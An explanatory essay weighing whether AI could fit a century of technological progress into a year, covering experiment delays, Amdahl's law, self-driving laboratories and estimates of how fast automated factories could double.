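An AI could have more control over research in some fields than in others. Software experiments run on computers, so an AI with enough computing power already runs its own. In drug development, the same AI might be only an adviser.

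A battery project with invented durations shows what each degree could change. One round of work takes people 26 weeks: six to analyse the last results and design a new cell, four to agree on a plan and schedule staff, four to do the laboratory work, eight to wait for a supplier to make a part, and four to charge and discharge the finished cell.

| Who is in control | Delay removed at this stage | What the project still waits for | Length of a round |
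|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | Everything | 26 weeks |
| AI as adviser | Analysis and design | Human decisions, laboratory staff, the supplier and the test | 20 weeks |
| AI as director | Meetings and scheduling | Laboratory staff, the supplier and the test | 16 weeks |
| AI with automated laboratories | Nights, weekends and most other pauses in laboratory work | The supplier and the test | 13 weeks |
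| AI with laboratories and factories | Most of the wait for the part | Manufacturing, laboratory work and the test | 6 weeks |

The last two rows assume that machines working around the clock do four ordinary weeks of laboratory work in one, and that the AI's own factory makes the part in a week. A real project might also have to wait for raw materials or legal permission.

Even with full control, each round is only about four times as fast. People would complete 200 rounds in a century, while the AI would complete eight or nine in a year. To match a century of progress, it would have to learn about 23 times as much from each round, by testing many more designs at once and choosing them better. That may be possible, since a factory could make thousands of different cells for each test, but faster thinking alone wouldn't be enough.

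Cotra asked Lee about an AI directing workers who wear head cameras and earpieces. Lee thought an AI might be able to run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hoped people would refuse. The workers would need much less training because the AI would supply the expertise, but they would still have to sleep, travel and work at human speed.

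Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need once robots did most of the work. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee expects far more, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a task, that person has to be in Chile. One such job can delay every part of a research project that depends on the mine.

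AIs would have the most complete form of control if they became what Cotra (2026) calls a self-sufficient AI population in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. These AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died, using their own mines, power plants, chip factories and robots. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%, with a median estimate of fifty years.

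To fit a century of technology into a year, the AI would need enough control that no important project spends much of the year waiting for people, though it could still buy copper from a mine they run. Most of the evidence about AI researchers addresses a far weaker condition.

### Intelligence as one input among many

A broader objection is that intelligence may never have been the main limit on technology. Human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, while technology has changed enormously. On this view, progress came from a growing collection of tools, institutions and energy sources, each of which helped people create the next. If one input became abundant, the others would soon limit progress.

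In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize who previously helped run Epoch AI, compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power increased dramatically, but many other changes may have been equally important.

Computers are some evidence for this view. They have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, and scientists use them constantly, yet world economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. If superhuman thinking were enough to transform growth, there might have been some sign of it by now.

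The usual reply is that computers took over only some of the thinking, so people still limit how fast the rest gets done. An AI that replaced researchers completely would remove that limit. The history of tools also leaves out the growth in the number of minds. Cotra describes a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, some of those ideas led to more food, and the food supported more people.

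Cotra adds that specific bottlenecks tend to look weaker when people examine them. She argues that they might keep growth below 1,000% a year without holding it to 2% or even 10%. This is a good reply to someone who expects AI to change very little, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that AI could fit a century of progress into a year. That would require productivity to grow by about 250% in the year, and even a fairly mild bottleneck could prevent it.

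How strong the objection is depends on what the AI controls. An AI that could only give advice would soon run short of tools that only people could make. 80,000 Hours expects that without robots, extra AIs would eventually have nothing useful to do, perhaps because everyone already had a hundred PhDs checking every small decision. An AI with its own factories could make many of the missing tools itself. But it would often have to use one generation of machines to build the next, and extra researchers couldn't build the third generation before the second one worked.

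## Experiments that cannot be hurried

Even an AI with its own factories would have to wait for its experiments to finish. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, that such waiting rules out any instant leap in technology. The title is his word for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems.

Kelly said that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He was answering a scenario in which such an AI takes over the internet's unused computing power and learns to design proteins within hours. It emails rush orders to laboratories that make proteins, and a courier delivers the proteins two days later. These then assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology.

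One of his reasons is that thinking does not produce data. He argued that nobody, however clever, could work out how the human body functions just by reading the scientific literature, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. His other reason is that data take time to collect. A cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell could run much faster, but researchers would still have to check it against real cells.

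The first reason is too strong, since people have sometimes found important theories by thinking harder about what they already knew, as Einstein did. The second is more convincing, but Kelly still hoped that a superhuman AI would speed up discovery significantly. He made a good case that a cure for ageing would not arrive within a day or a year, but he gave no figure for how much AI could speed up research as a whole.

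### How a fixed delay limits a project

A formula from computing can supply such a figure. It takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who in 1967 pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Suppose AI can do a share *p* of a project *s* times as fast, and nothing can shorten the rest. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

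If the project used to take one year, the fixed part still takes 1 − *p* years, and everything else now takes *p*/*s* years.

| Share of the time that nothing can shorten | Speed-up if everything else is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if everything else is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,000 |

A fixed share of 10% therefore limits the project to a tenfold speed-up, however intelligent the AI is. A hundredfold speed-up requires a fixed share of 1% or less, and at exactly 1% everything else has to take no time.

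Trials in patients limit how much AI could speed up drug development. Suppose a ten-year programme consists of four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. If AI did the laboratory work instantly, the drug would still take six years, a speedup of only 1.7 times. These durations are assumptions, but other plausible splits also give small speedups, from 2.5 times if trials take four of the ten years to 1.25 times if they take eight.

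Trials can be much shorter than that. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He blames much of the usual delay on drugs that barely work, because researchers need very large studies to tell a small benefit from chance. A drug with three times the effect generally needs about a ninth as many patients. For very effective drugs, he expects about a year from start to finish.

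Cutting the ten-year programme to one year would speed it up tenfold, and cutting it to nine months would speed it up 13-fold. Even Amodei's two months would be only a 60-fold speed-up. For a 100-fold speed-up, researchers would have to design, test and approve the drug in 37 days. Legal requirements account for some of the time that trials take, but even if the law changed, researchers would still have to wait just as long for a tumour to shrink.

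Amdahl's law applies to one project, or to a chain of projects in which each needs the results of the last. It doesn't limit how many projects can run side by side. Suppose an AI designed a century's worth of drugs on its first day and started all the trials at once. None would be ready after one year, but all would be ready after six, an average speed-up of about 17. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly say that a fixed lag of a few years would delay, but not prevent, the century of progress in a decade that they forecast.

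In that example, a century's worth of drugs would arrive within a single year, after five years with none. But an AI could not design them all on the first day if some depended on what doctors learned from giving patients earlier ones.

### Ways to wait less

The futurist writer Michael Anissimov replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He listed four ways to speed up experimentation: running experiments faster, running them more efficiently, running many in parallel and choosing the most useful ones. He also argued that a more intelligent mind would need less data.

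**Needing less data.** Anissimov's evidence includes inventions that people could have made much earlier. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Amodei's more recent example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. CRISPR is the stronger example because many trained biologists were looking for such tools in those years.

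An AI could probably find more overlooked ideas like this. It would still have to make them work, and researchers have needed years of further experiments to make CRISPR more accurate and to aim it at particular cell types.

Anissimov also describes a study in which half the participants recognised a picture of Napoleon made of only 42 pixels. He takes this as evidence that a mind with the right methods can learn a lot from very little data. But the participants had seen Napoleon's face before, so most of the information was already in their memories. An AI studying a truly new disease or material might have no such prior knowledge to use.

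**Running experiments in parallel.** Anissimov mentions a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He imagines warehouses of such machines running hundreds of millions of experiments at the same time. Parallel testing works well for finding the best of many known options, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one result. It also doesn't help when researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

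Testing more people in parallel can sometimes shorten a trial, though. Suppose a trial has to record 300 heart attacks to show whether a drug prevents them, and 1% of the participants have one each year. The trial takes three years with 10,000 participants but less than four months with 100,000, if that many are willing to join. But a four-month trial would miss a side effect that takes five years to appear, however many people took part.

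**Choosing better experiments.** *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies in which algorithms chose the next experiment in materials science and chemistry. In the median case, the comparison method needed six times as many experiments to get an equally good result, with a range of 1.3 to 100 times. When experiments run one after another, the median saving cuts the waiting time to a sixth.

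Most of these studies compared the algorithm with random search, which is easy to beat. In one comparison with people, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the algorithm needed ten. Another study compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a problem with ten variables. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but the algorithm overtook them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

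These algorithms are simple compared with a superintelligence, so the figures do not measure how well experiments could be chosen in principle. Anissimov imagines a mind that learns from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. But Adesiji and colleagues also found that the algorithms' advantage over random search peaks after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks, because random search eventually explores the same possibilities. A laboratory that can run enormous numbers of experiments therefore gains less from choosing them well, so a forecaster can't simply multiply the two advantages.

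**Making experiments smaller or faster.** Anissimov suggests replacing a weight dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond falling inside a tiny vacuum chamber. Falling 56 metres takes 3.4 seconds and falling one millimetre takes 0.014 seconds, so the smaller experiment would be about 240 times faster. Shrinking an experiment speeds up diffusion even more, because molecules that have a tenth as far to spread need about a hundredth of the time. But cells don't divide faster in a smaller dish.

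Heat can also speed up some experiments. Many chemical reactions run roughly twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming, so engineers can store a battery 30 °C above its normal temperature and see about eight years of ageing in one. They have to assume that the hot battery fails in the same way as a cool one. Tests on cell cultures instead of animals, or on animals instead of people, involve a similar assumption. Researchers may need one slow experiment to confirm that the fast substitute gives the right answers, but they can then use the substitute many times.

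Computer simulations could avoid most of the waiting. Anissimov expects superintelligent AIs to build computers powerful enough to simulate hours of activity in large objects, atom by atom, and then to find rules of thumb that make most of that detail unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulations could often replace experiments in materials science, robotics and pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body.

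Anissimov agrees with Kelly that physical experiments would still have to verify the models, but they disagree about how often. If a single experiment could validate a model for a million later uses, simulation would remove nearly all the waiting. That is realistic for bridges, because engineers know the relevant physics very well, but much less so for a new drug, whose effects may depend on parts of the body that nobody has measured.

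An AI could also aim for technologies that need less testing. Anissimov suggests that people might live indefinitely if doctors could repair the damage of ageing faster than it accumulates, even without fully understanding how cells age. An AI could also postpone medicine and concentrate on electronics, materials and software, but a century of progress across most major fields would have to include some slow ones.

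Anissimov's historical evidence is the Second World War. He thinks innovation ran three or four times as fast then as before, with radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving within six years. His estimate may be too high, because engineers had begun work on radar and jet engines before the war. Even if it is right, it shows only that people can speed up research several-fold when they try hard.

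The weakest part of his reply is the suggestion that a superintelligence might have a calendar of microseconds, so that human "calendar time" would mean as little to it as a squirrel's sense of time means to people. People achieve more in a year than squirrels do, but an acorn buried by a person takes as long to become an oak as one buried by a squirrel.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

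Self-driving laboratories, which combine robotic equipment with software that chooses the experiments, already use several of these methods. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their basic cycle. The software selects an experiment based on current knowledge and translates it into instructions, the machines carry it out, and the software analyses the data and selects the next experiment.

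Such a laboratory can be fast by running many experiments in parallel or by finishing each one quickly. With *N* machines and experiments that each take time *τ*, it completes about *N*/*τ* experiments per unit of time. Doubling the number of machines doubles that rate, but only a smaller *τ* brings the next result sooner. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) uses a similar formula for AI experiments and divides *τ* into time for running, evaluating, queueing and logging. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that laboratories always report how long a batch takes and how many devices worked in parallel.

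One of the best-documented examples is a joint project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's robots prepared and tested the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The project ran for six rounds over six months.

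The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures, or about 200 a day. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. The robots allowed many more experiments per day, but each reaction still generally took 20 hours.

People also contributed to the result. They prepared and loaded the chemicals, and after the third round they improved the DNA and cell extract used in every mixture. From the fourth round on, GPT-5 had internet access and a copy of the paper describing the previous record. Smith and colleagues credit the large improvement in that round to all these changes combined. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says the project demonstrated the gains on only one protein.

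The cheapest mixture produced about ten times as much protein in small tubes as in the shallow wells that the robots used, probably because the wells let in less oxygen. Results from a fast test may therefore not hold under other conditions.

The six rounds of 20-hour reactions add up to five days, less than 3% of the six months. If everything else had been instant, and the laboratory had owned enough equipment to run each round's reactions at the same time, the project would have gone about 36 times as fast. Some batches were shaken and ran for only six hours. If that always worked as well as 20 hours, the project could have gone up to about 120 times as fast.

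The calculation covers only one project and ignores the time needed to make the ingredients, but it suggests that in some kinds of chemistry most of the delay comes from handling, scheduling and equipment shortages. An AI that ran its own laboratories could reduce all three, so Kelly's objection is much weaker here than for drug trials.

A University of Toronto project aims to shorten the time it takes to set up a laboratory for a new kind of experiment. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues used AI agents to develop the robot skills and procedures that an experiment needed. Their robots then ran 96 reactions at once, for eight hours at 60 °C, to make quantum dots, which are tiny crystals that emit light. That averages one reaction every five minutes, but even the first result took at least eight hours.

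At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, bake and analyse powders to make new materials. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A century of progress in a year would also be a 100-fold speedup, but the A-Lab figure measures how fast the lab works, not how much it discovers. The A-Lab announced dozens of new materials in *Nature* in 2023, and the paper later needed a correction after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new.

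The robots still need human help. When a rack jams or a sample spills in the middle of the night, work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely, using the laboratory's cameras.

Other projects from late 2026 were notable more for what the systems could do than for speed:

- A laboratory called AutoDNA at Shanghai Jiao Tong University coordinated more than 20 types of instrument through over 11,000 steps of biological experiments, according to NetEase Technology's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026).
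- Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that identifies open questions about yeast, proposes experiments and evaluates the results, as Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) explains.
- Google connected AI agents to a robot that handles liquids, so that they could design molecules, test them and revise their designs. Zhang Mengran (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports that in one test the system picked out a molecule as an improvement, but control experiments showed that it did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

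Google describes its system as a research prototype, and scientists still check its plans and supervise the robot. The mistaken molecule illustrates why experiments remain necessary. The system recovered quickly because another round was cheap and short, whereas a trial in patients would have been slow and expensive.

### Which fields have to wait longest

Amodei treats waiting as one of several things that limit what intelligence can do. He suggests thinking about "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and research may similarly gain little from more thinking. His list of limiting factors has five entries:

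- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people all take time to respond.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people.
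- **Physical laws.** For example, nothing can travel faster than light.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might design a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, or help build a bigger accelerator. He may well be right over ten years, but in a single year AI would have to both develop the new tool and use it.

The effect of waiting differs enormously between fields. The following ranking is a rough estimate, with the fields that wait least at the top.

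| Field | What researchers wait for | Length of one round | Rounds that fit into a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer to check a proof | Seconds to hours | Thousands |
| Software | Tests and training runs | Minutes to months | About 50,000 of ten minutes, or four of three months |
| Chemistry | Reactions | Hours to days | About 440 of 20 hours |
| Drug development | Changes in patients' health | Months to years | Six of two months, or none of six years |
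| Particle physics | A new accelerator, then enough collisions | Years | None, if the question needs a new accelerator |
| Ageing | Changes in people's bodies | Years to decades | None, if the treatment has to start early in life |

Software experiments vary widely in length because researchers can often choose how long they last. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* limited its trials to ten minutes so that each result could guide the next proposal. Such short trials are useful for comparing versions of a program, but they may not predict how a much larger system behaves.

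Particle physics would be the slowest field to speed up if an AI could only give advice. But most of the delay comes from building accelerators, which an AI with many factories might do faster. It could speed up research on ageing much less. A large trial might show within months that a treatment quickly reduced deaths among 80-year-olds, but it would take decades to prove that a treatment slowed ageing from the age of 30.

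Amodei thinks ageing research needs a reliable biological marker, such as a substance in the blood that shows how fast someone is ageing. Researchers could then see within months whether a treatment was working. They could look for such a marker now in stored blood from people whose later health they already know. Those samples could show that the marker predicts an early death, but researchers would have to treat people and wait to learn whether changing the marker prevents one.

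If the time experiments take were the only limit, a century of progress in a year looks possible for mathematics and much of software, and conceivable for fast kinds of chemistry. It looks very unlikely for most of medicine.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Whole fields are still a crude unit, because two drugs or two machines can need very different tests. The alternative from Epoch AI, estimating one technology at a time, has three steps:

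1. Choose a technology and define it precisely. Epoch AI's example is a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do. One might assume, for instance, that each AI can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a widely used AI chip.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

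The method builds on exploratory engineering, in which people work out whether a future technology is physically possible and how someone might build it. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for self-copying probes, starting from a design published in the 1980s. They argued that humanity could launch a project within decades to colonise the entire reachable universe. Epoch AI wants similar studies that include explicit assumptions about AI.

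One objection is that the future is too uncertain for anyone to predict its technology. Epoch AI replies that such predictions have sometimes succeeded. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, described how three satellites above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around the world about 19 years before anyone did it reliably. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples because they succeeded, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failures.

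Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests first estimating what a billion AIs could do if they were only as good as top human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they could not, the estimate is less informative, because a smarter AI might find a route they missed. It would still show which step the smarter AI had to avoid or shorten.

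Suppose a million expert-level AIs that think 100 times as fast as people and operate automated laboratories are developing a vaccine against a common virus. They might need one week to design the vaccine, two weeks to test it on cells, six weeks to test it on animals, two weeks for a small safety trial and 16 weeks for a large trial. These durations are invented but plausible, and they add up to 27 weeks. Thinking ten times faster still would save at most the one week of design.

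If the large trial failed and the AIs needed its results to design a second vaccine, the total would rise to 54 weeks, just over a year. They could reduce that risk by testing twenty different vaccines at once. If they were instead developing a treatment that begins at age 30 and delays the diseases of old age by ten years, they could design it just as quickly but would then have to wait decades for proof that it worked.

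## How fast factories could build more factories

The AIs in the vaccine example already had laboratories. In practice, somebody has to build the laboratories, the instruments inside them, and the chips and power stations that run the AIs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that progress in some kinds of technology will speed up only once industry is growing quickly, because until then researchers will lack equipment for their experiments.

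One version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's model includes equipment and physical labour. In that version, fitting a century of progress into a year would take about 200,000 times the present amount of thinking. Having twice as much equipment and physical labour throughout the year would reduce that to about 150,000 times, and having a hundred times as much of both would reduce it to about 27,000 times.

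Factories can't multiply quickly today because there aren't enough free workers to staff them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, leaving little for new factories. Machines that could build and staff factories would remove the labor limit, and physical production could then grow very fast, in what is called an industrial explosion. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, while automating research might not.

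### Three stages of growth

Forethought divides an industrial explosion into stages:

1. AI directs human workers, and output rises about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The number of robots at first doubles about once a year.
3. Very small machines take over much of the building, and the doubling time might fall to weeks or days.

Forethought expects the feedback loop of factories building more factories to begin later and move more slowly than the one in AI research. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is ready, but would need years to make millions of robots.

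*The Industrial Explosion* gets its tenfold figure by multiplying three gains. Workers become about twice as productive, organisations become about three times as productive, and the manual workforce doubles as people leave office jobs that AI now does. The product is 12, which the report rounds to 10. Its evidence is that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.

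This is probably too high. The gains overlap, because a top firm may owe part of its advantage to better workers. Better instructions also can't get ten times as much steel out of the same furnace. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts machines and materials as well as labour. A factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one, and only about a third of the spread comes from things like management that AI could plausibly improve. On those figures, good management would raise an average factory's output by less than 20%.

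Companies could start using AI to direct workers quite quickly, since this needs no new machines. Forethought sets no date and notes that regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the pace. Even a tenfold gain within a few years would happen only once, so growth that keeps compounding has to come from the robots.

### How long robots would take to double

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, with people doing much of the work. Forethought imagines a network of factories that can together reproduce the whole network, rather than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. The factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

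Forethought makes two rough estimates of how long factories would take to double their capital with current physical technology. The first uses data from 2022, when US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital they used. If all that output were new capital, their capital would double in about two years. Superhuman management might shorten this by a factor of 2 to 4, to a year or less.

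The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But its price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots would require new factories, which normally take one or two years to build. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then roughly halves it because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots.

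Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. But the number of robots could double that quickly only if there were enough spare factories, metal and electricity to build them.

Forethought's conclusions aren't quite consistent. The main text says the first doublings would each take about a year, while the appendix concludes that they would take "a few years". Over a decade, a one-year doubling time gives about 1,000-fold growth, but a three-year doubling time gives only tenfold.

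Binder's own method is more thorough. US government tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others, so they show how much steel goes into machinery and how much machinery it takes to make steel. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder combines the 2017 tables with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He replaces human workers with robots and computers in the model, then calculates how fast the whole economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Each row of the table below adds a complication to the row above.

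| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with normal downtime | Doubling time if factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming some of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

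Binder expects that an autonomous economy that reinvested all its output would double in 9 to 14 months. The two methods share some assumptions, but their similar results are reassuring.

These figures describe an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. The actual economy also makes a lot of consumer goods and services, and would take time to change over. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery and metal production double within months of full automation, but energy production can't double within the first two years, even if people consume no more than they do now. With realistic delays, energy production takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Reusing existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, partly because much of what exists is housing.

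The model also assumes that one planner makes the best possible investments. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the tables can show what machines could produce but not whether anyone would order the machines.

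### A hundredfold increase in a year

An AI that had to equip every major field of research at once would need a very large expansion of industry. A factor of 100 is a convenient test, though a century of new technology wouldn't necessarily require that much growth.

Growing 100-fold takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings. To fit them into 365 days, capacity would have to double every 55 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow 100-fold |
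|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4-fold | 13 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 2.2 years |
| 55 days | 100-fold | 1 year |

With a one-year doubling time, then, the AI would finish the year with only twice the capacity it started with.

Growth could accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought has no reliable data on how quickly robots get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, so it uses figures from other industries. It guesses that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled, with three as the figure for the economy as a whole.

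Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Each doubling then takes about 21% less time than the last, and the first hundredfold increase takes 3.8 years. If the pattern continued, the year starting about three and a half years in would by itself bring a hundredfold increase, and by its end the number of factories would be doubling every three weeks. With the most optimistic figure, where the growth rate doubles every time the number of robots doubles, the first hundredfold increase would still take almost two years.

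A hundredfold year is therefore much more plausible later in an industrial explosion than at the beginning. The calculation also leads to infinite growth within five years, which is impossible, so some limit must apply before then. One candidate is Ord's minimum generation time, which for industry would be the shortest time needed to build a working factory.

### Faster doubling with known methods

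Today's factories suit an economy where workers are expensive and loans are cheap. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out how much faster an automated economy could grow if its builders used existing technology differently. They could leave out offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a 30-year lifespan adds little value in an economy that doubles every year.

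If robots made labour cheap, some old methods would become economical again. A steel mill from 1947, for example, employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. Binder combines all these changes and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, which would mean growing about threefold to eightfold in a year.

Delays become a serious obstacle beyond that point. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has only one kind of capital. If each unit of capital makes *k* units of new capital a year, and new capital takes a time *τ* to start working, the growth rate *g* satisfies:

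*g* = *k* e^(−*gτ*)

When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, *g* is close to *k*. When the delay is long, making the factories more productive hardly raises *g*.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is about as fast as anyone builds a large factory now. Materials arrive throughout construction, so Binder counts a six-month project as an average delay of three months. An economy growing 100-fold a year would grow 3.2-fold in three months. To grow that fast despite the delay, it would need factories so productive that, if new equipment could start work immediately, they would double their capacity every 17 days.

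More robots could shorten construction, but concrete still has to set and furnace linings have to cure. A new chip factory also needs time to raise the share of its chips that work. Binder leaves out the long waits for turbines and transformers because most of that time is spent in a queue, not on building the machines. Leaving them out makes sense for a mature robot economy, but an AI in its first year would have to join the queue or build a rival supplier.

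A commenter on Binder's post suggests speeding up production by making the machines smaller. Most industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The commenter calculated a doubling time of about five weeks for a miniature machine shop, which could later build full-sized equipment. Five weeks is well under 55 days, but the commenter calls the analysis crude, and it covers only a machine shop rather than a whole economy, as Binder's does.

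### Fast-breeding animals and thin solar panels

Forethought uses biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast factories could multiply. Some bacterial populations double in hours, though bacteria may be too simple to direct the construction of complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days, while rat populations can double in about six weeks. If factories multiplied as fast as rats, capacity would grow about 400-fold in a year.

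Epoch AI accepts that these examples prove physical things can double quickly, but considers them weak evidence about machines. Nobody knows whether the comparison holds, and people can keep answering one comparison with another, which Epoch AI calls "reference class tennis". A sceptic could choose elephants, which take about a decade to double at best. Robots would also have to mine and refine their own materials, whereas rats eat food that other living things have already made.

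A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* raised the more specific objection that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy to make another set. Today's solar equipment does badly on this test. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, it needs about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself, counting everything in its supply chain.

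Binder therefore designed a solar power system that could reproduce as fast as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, a family of crystals that can convert sunlight to electricity in films less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Every part lasts one year, compared with about 25 years for current panels.

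The panel alone takes about 4.1 million joules per square metre to make. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At 25% efficiency, with another fifth lost to dust, heat and wiring, each square metre of panel delivers about 40 watts, so it would collect that energy in 28 hours.

A useful power system also has to work at night and send electricity to where people or machines need it. Binder adds converters, iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, which raises the energy payback time to about 10 days. The factories that make this equipment also need energy and take time to build. Including them gives a minimum doubling time of 16 days, and the other versions of the design range from 9 to 23 days.

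The design depends on robots being plentiful, and Binder allows for decades of engineering advances. No manufacturer yet makes the perovskite cells at large scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder developed the design with an AI model, Claude, which he also used to estimate the size of the factories. He warns readers not to take the exact figures too seriously, but thinks a payback time of around 10 days is fairly robust because the energy use is spread over many materials.

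Sixteen days is well below 55, so energy alone might not prevent a hundredfold increase in a year once such a system was in production. But the rest of the economy might not keep up. Binder finds that, with current production methods, making energy free would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about 7 months to 5.5, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

Space would also become a problem. Binder's table lists current world power as 18 terawatts, and covering all the land on Earth with his panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts. Panels supplying a hundred times current world power would therefore cover roughly 30% of the land.

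### Machines built atom by atom

Forethought's last stage relies on molecular manufacturing, which uses machines small enough to work at the scale of atoms. Bostrom's list of future technologies also depends on it.

Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves and build complicated structures. Smaller things tend to be faster to build, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and so can take in material more quickly. Engineers have sketched possible routes to a general-purpose machine that could assemble almost any object from atoms, including a copy of itself, but nobody has built one.

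Energy would limit even perfect molecular machines. Binder argues that if they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would have much the same overheads as his solar design, so their energy supply would still take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. Algae double every couple of hours, but they don't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

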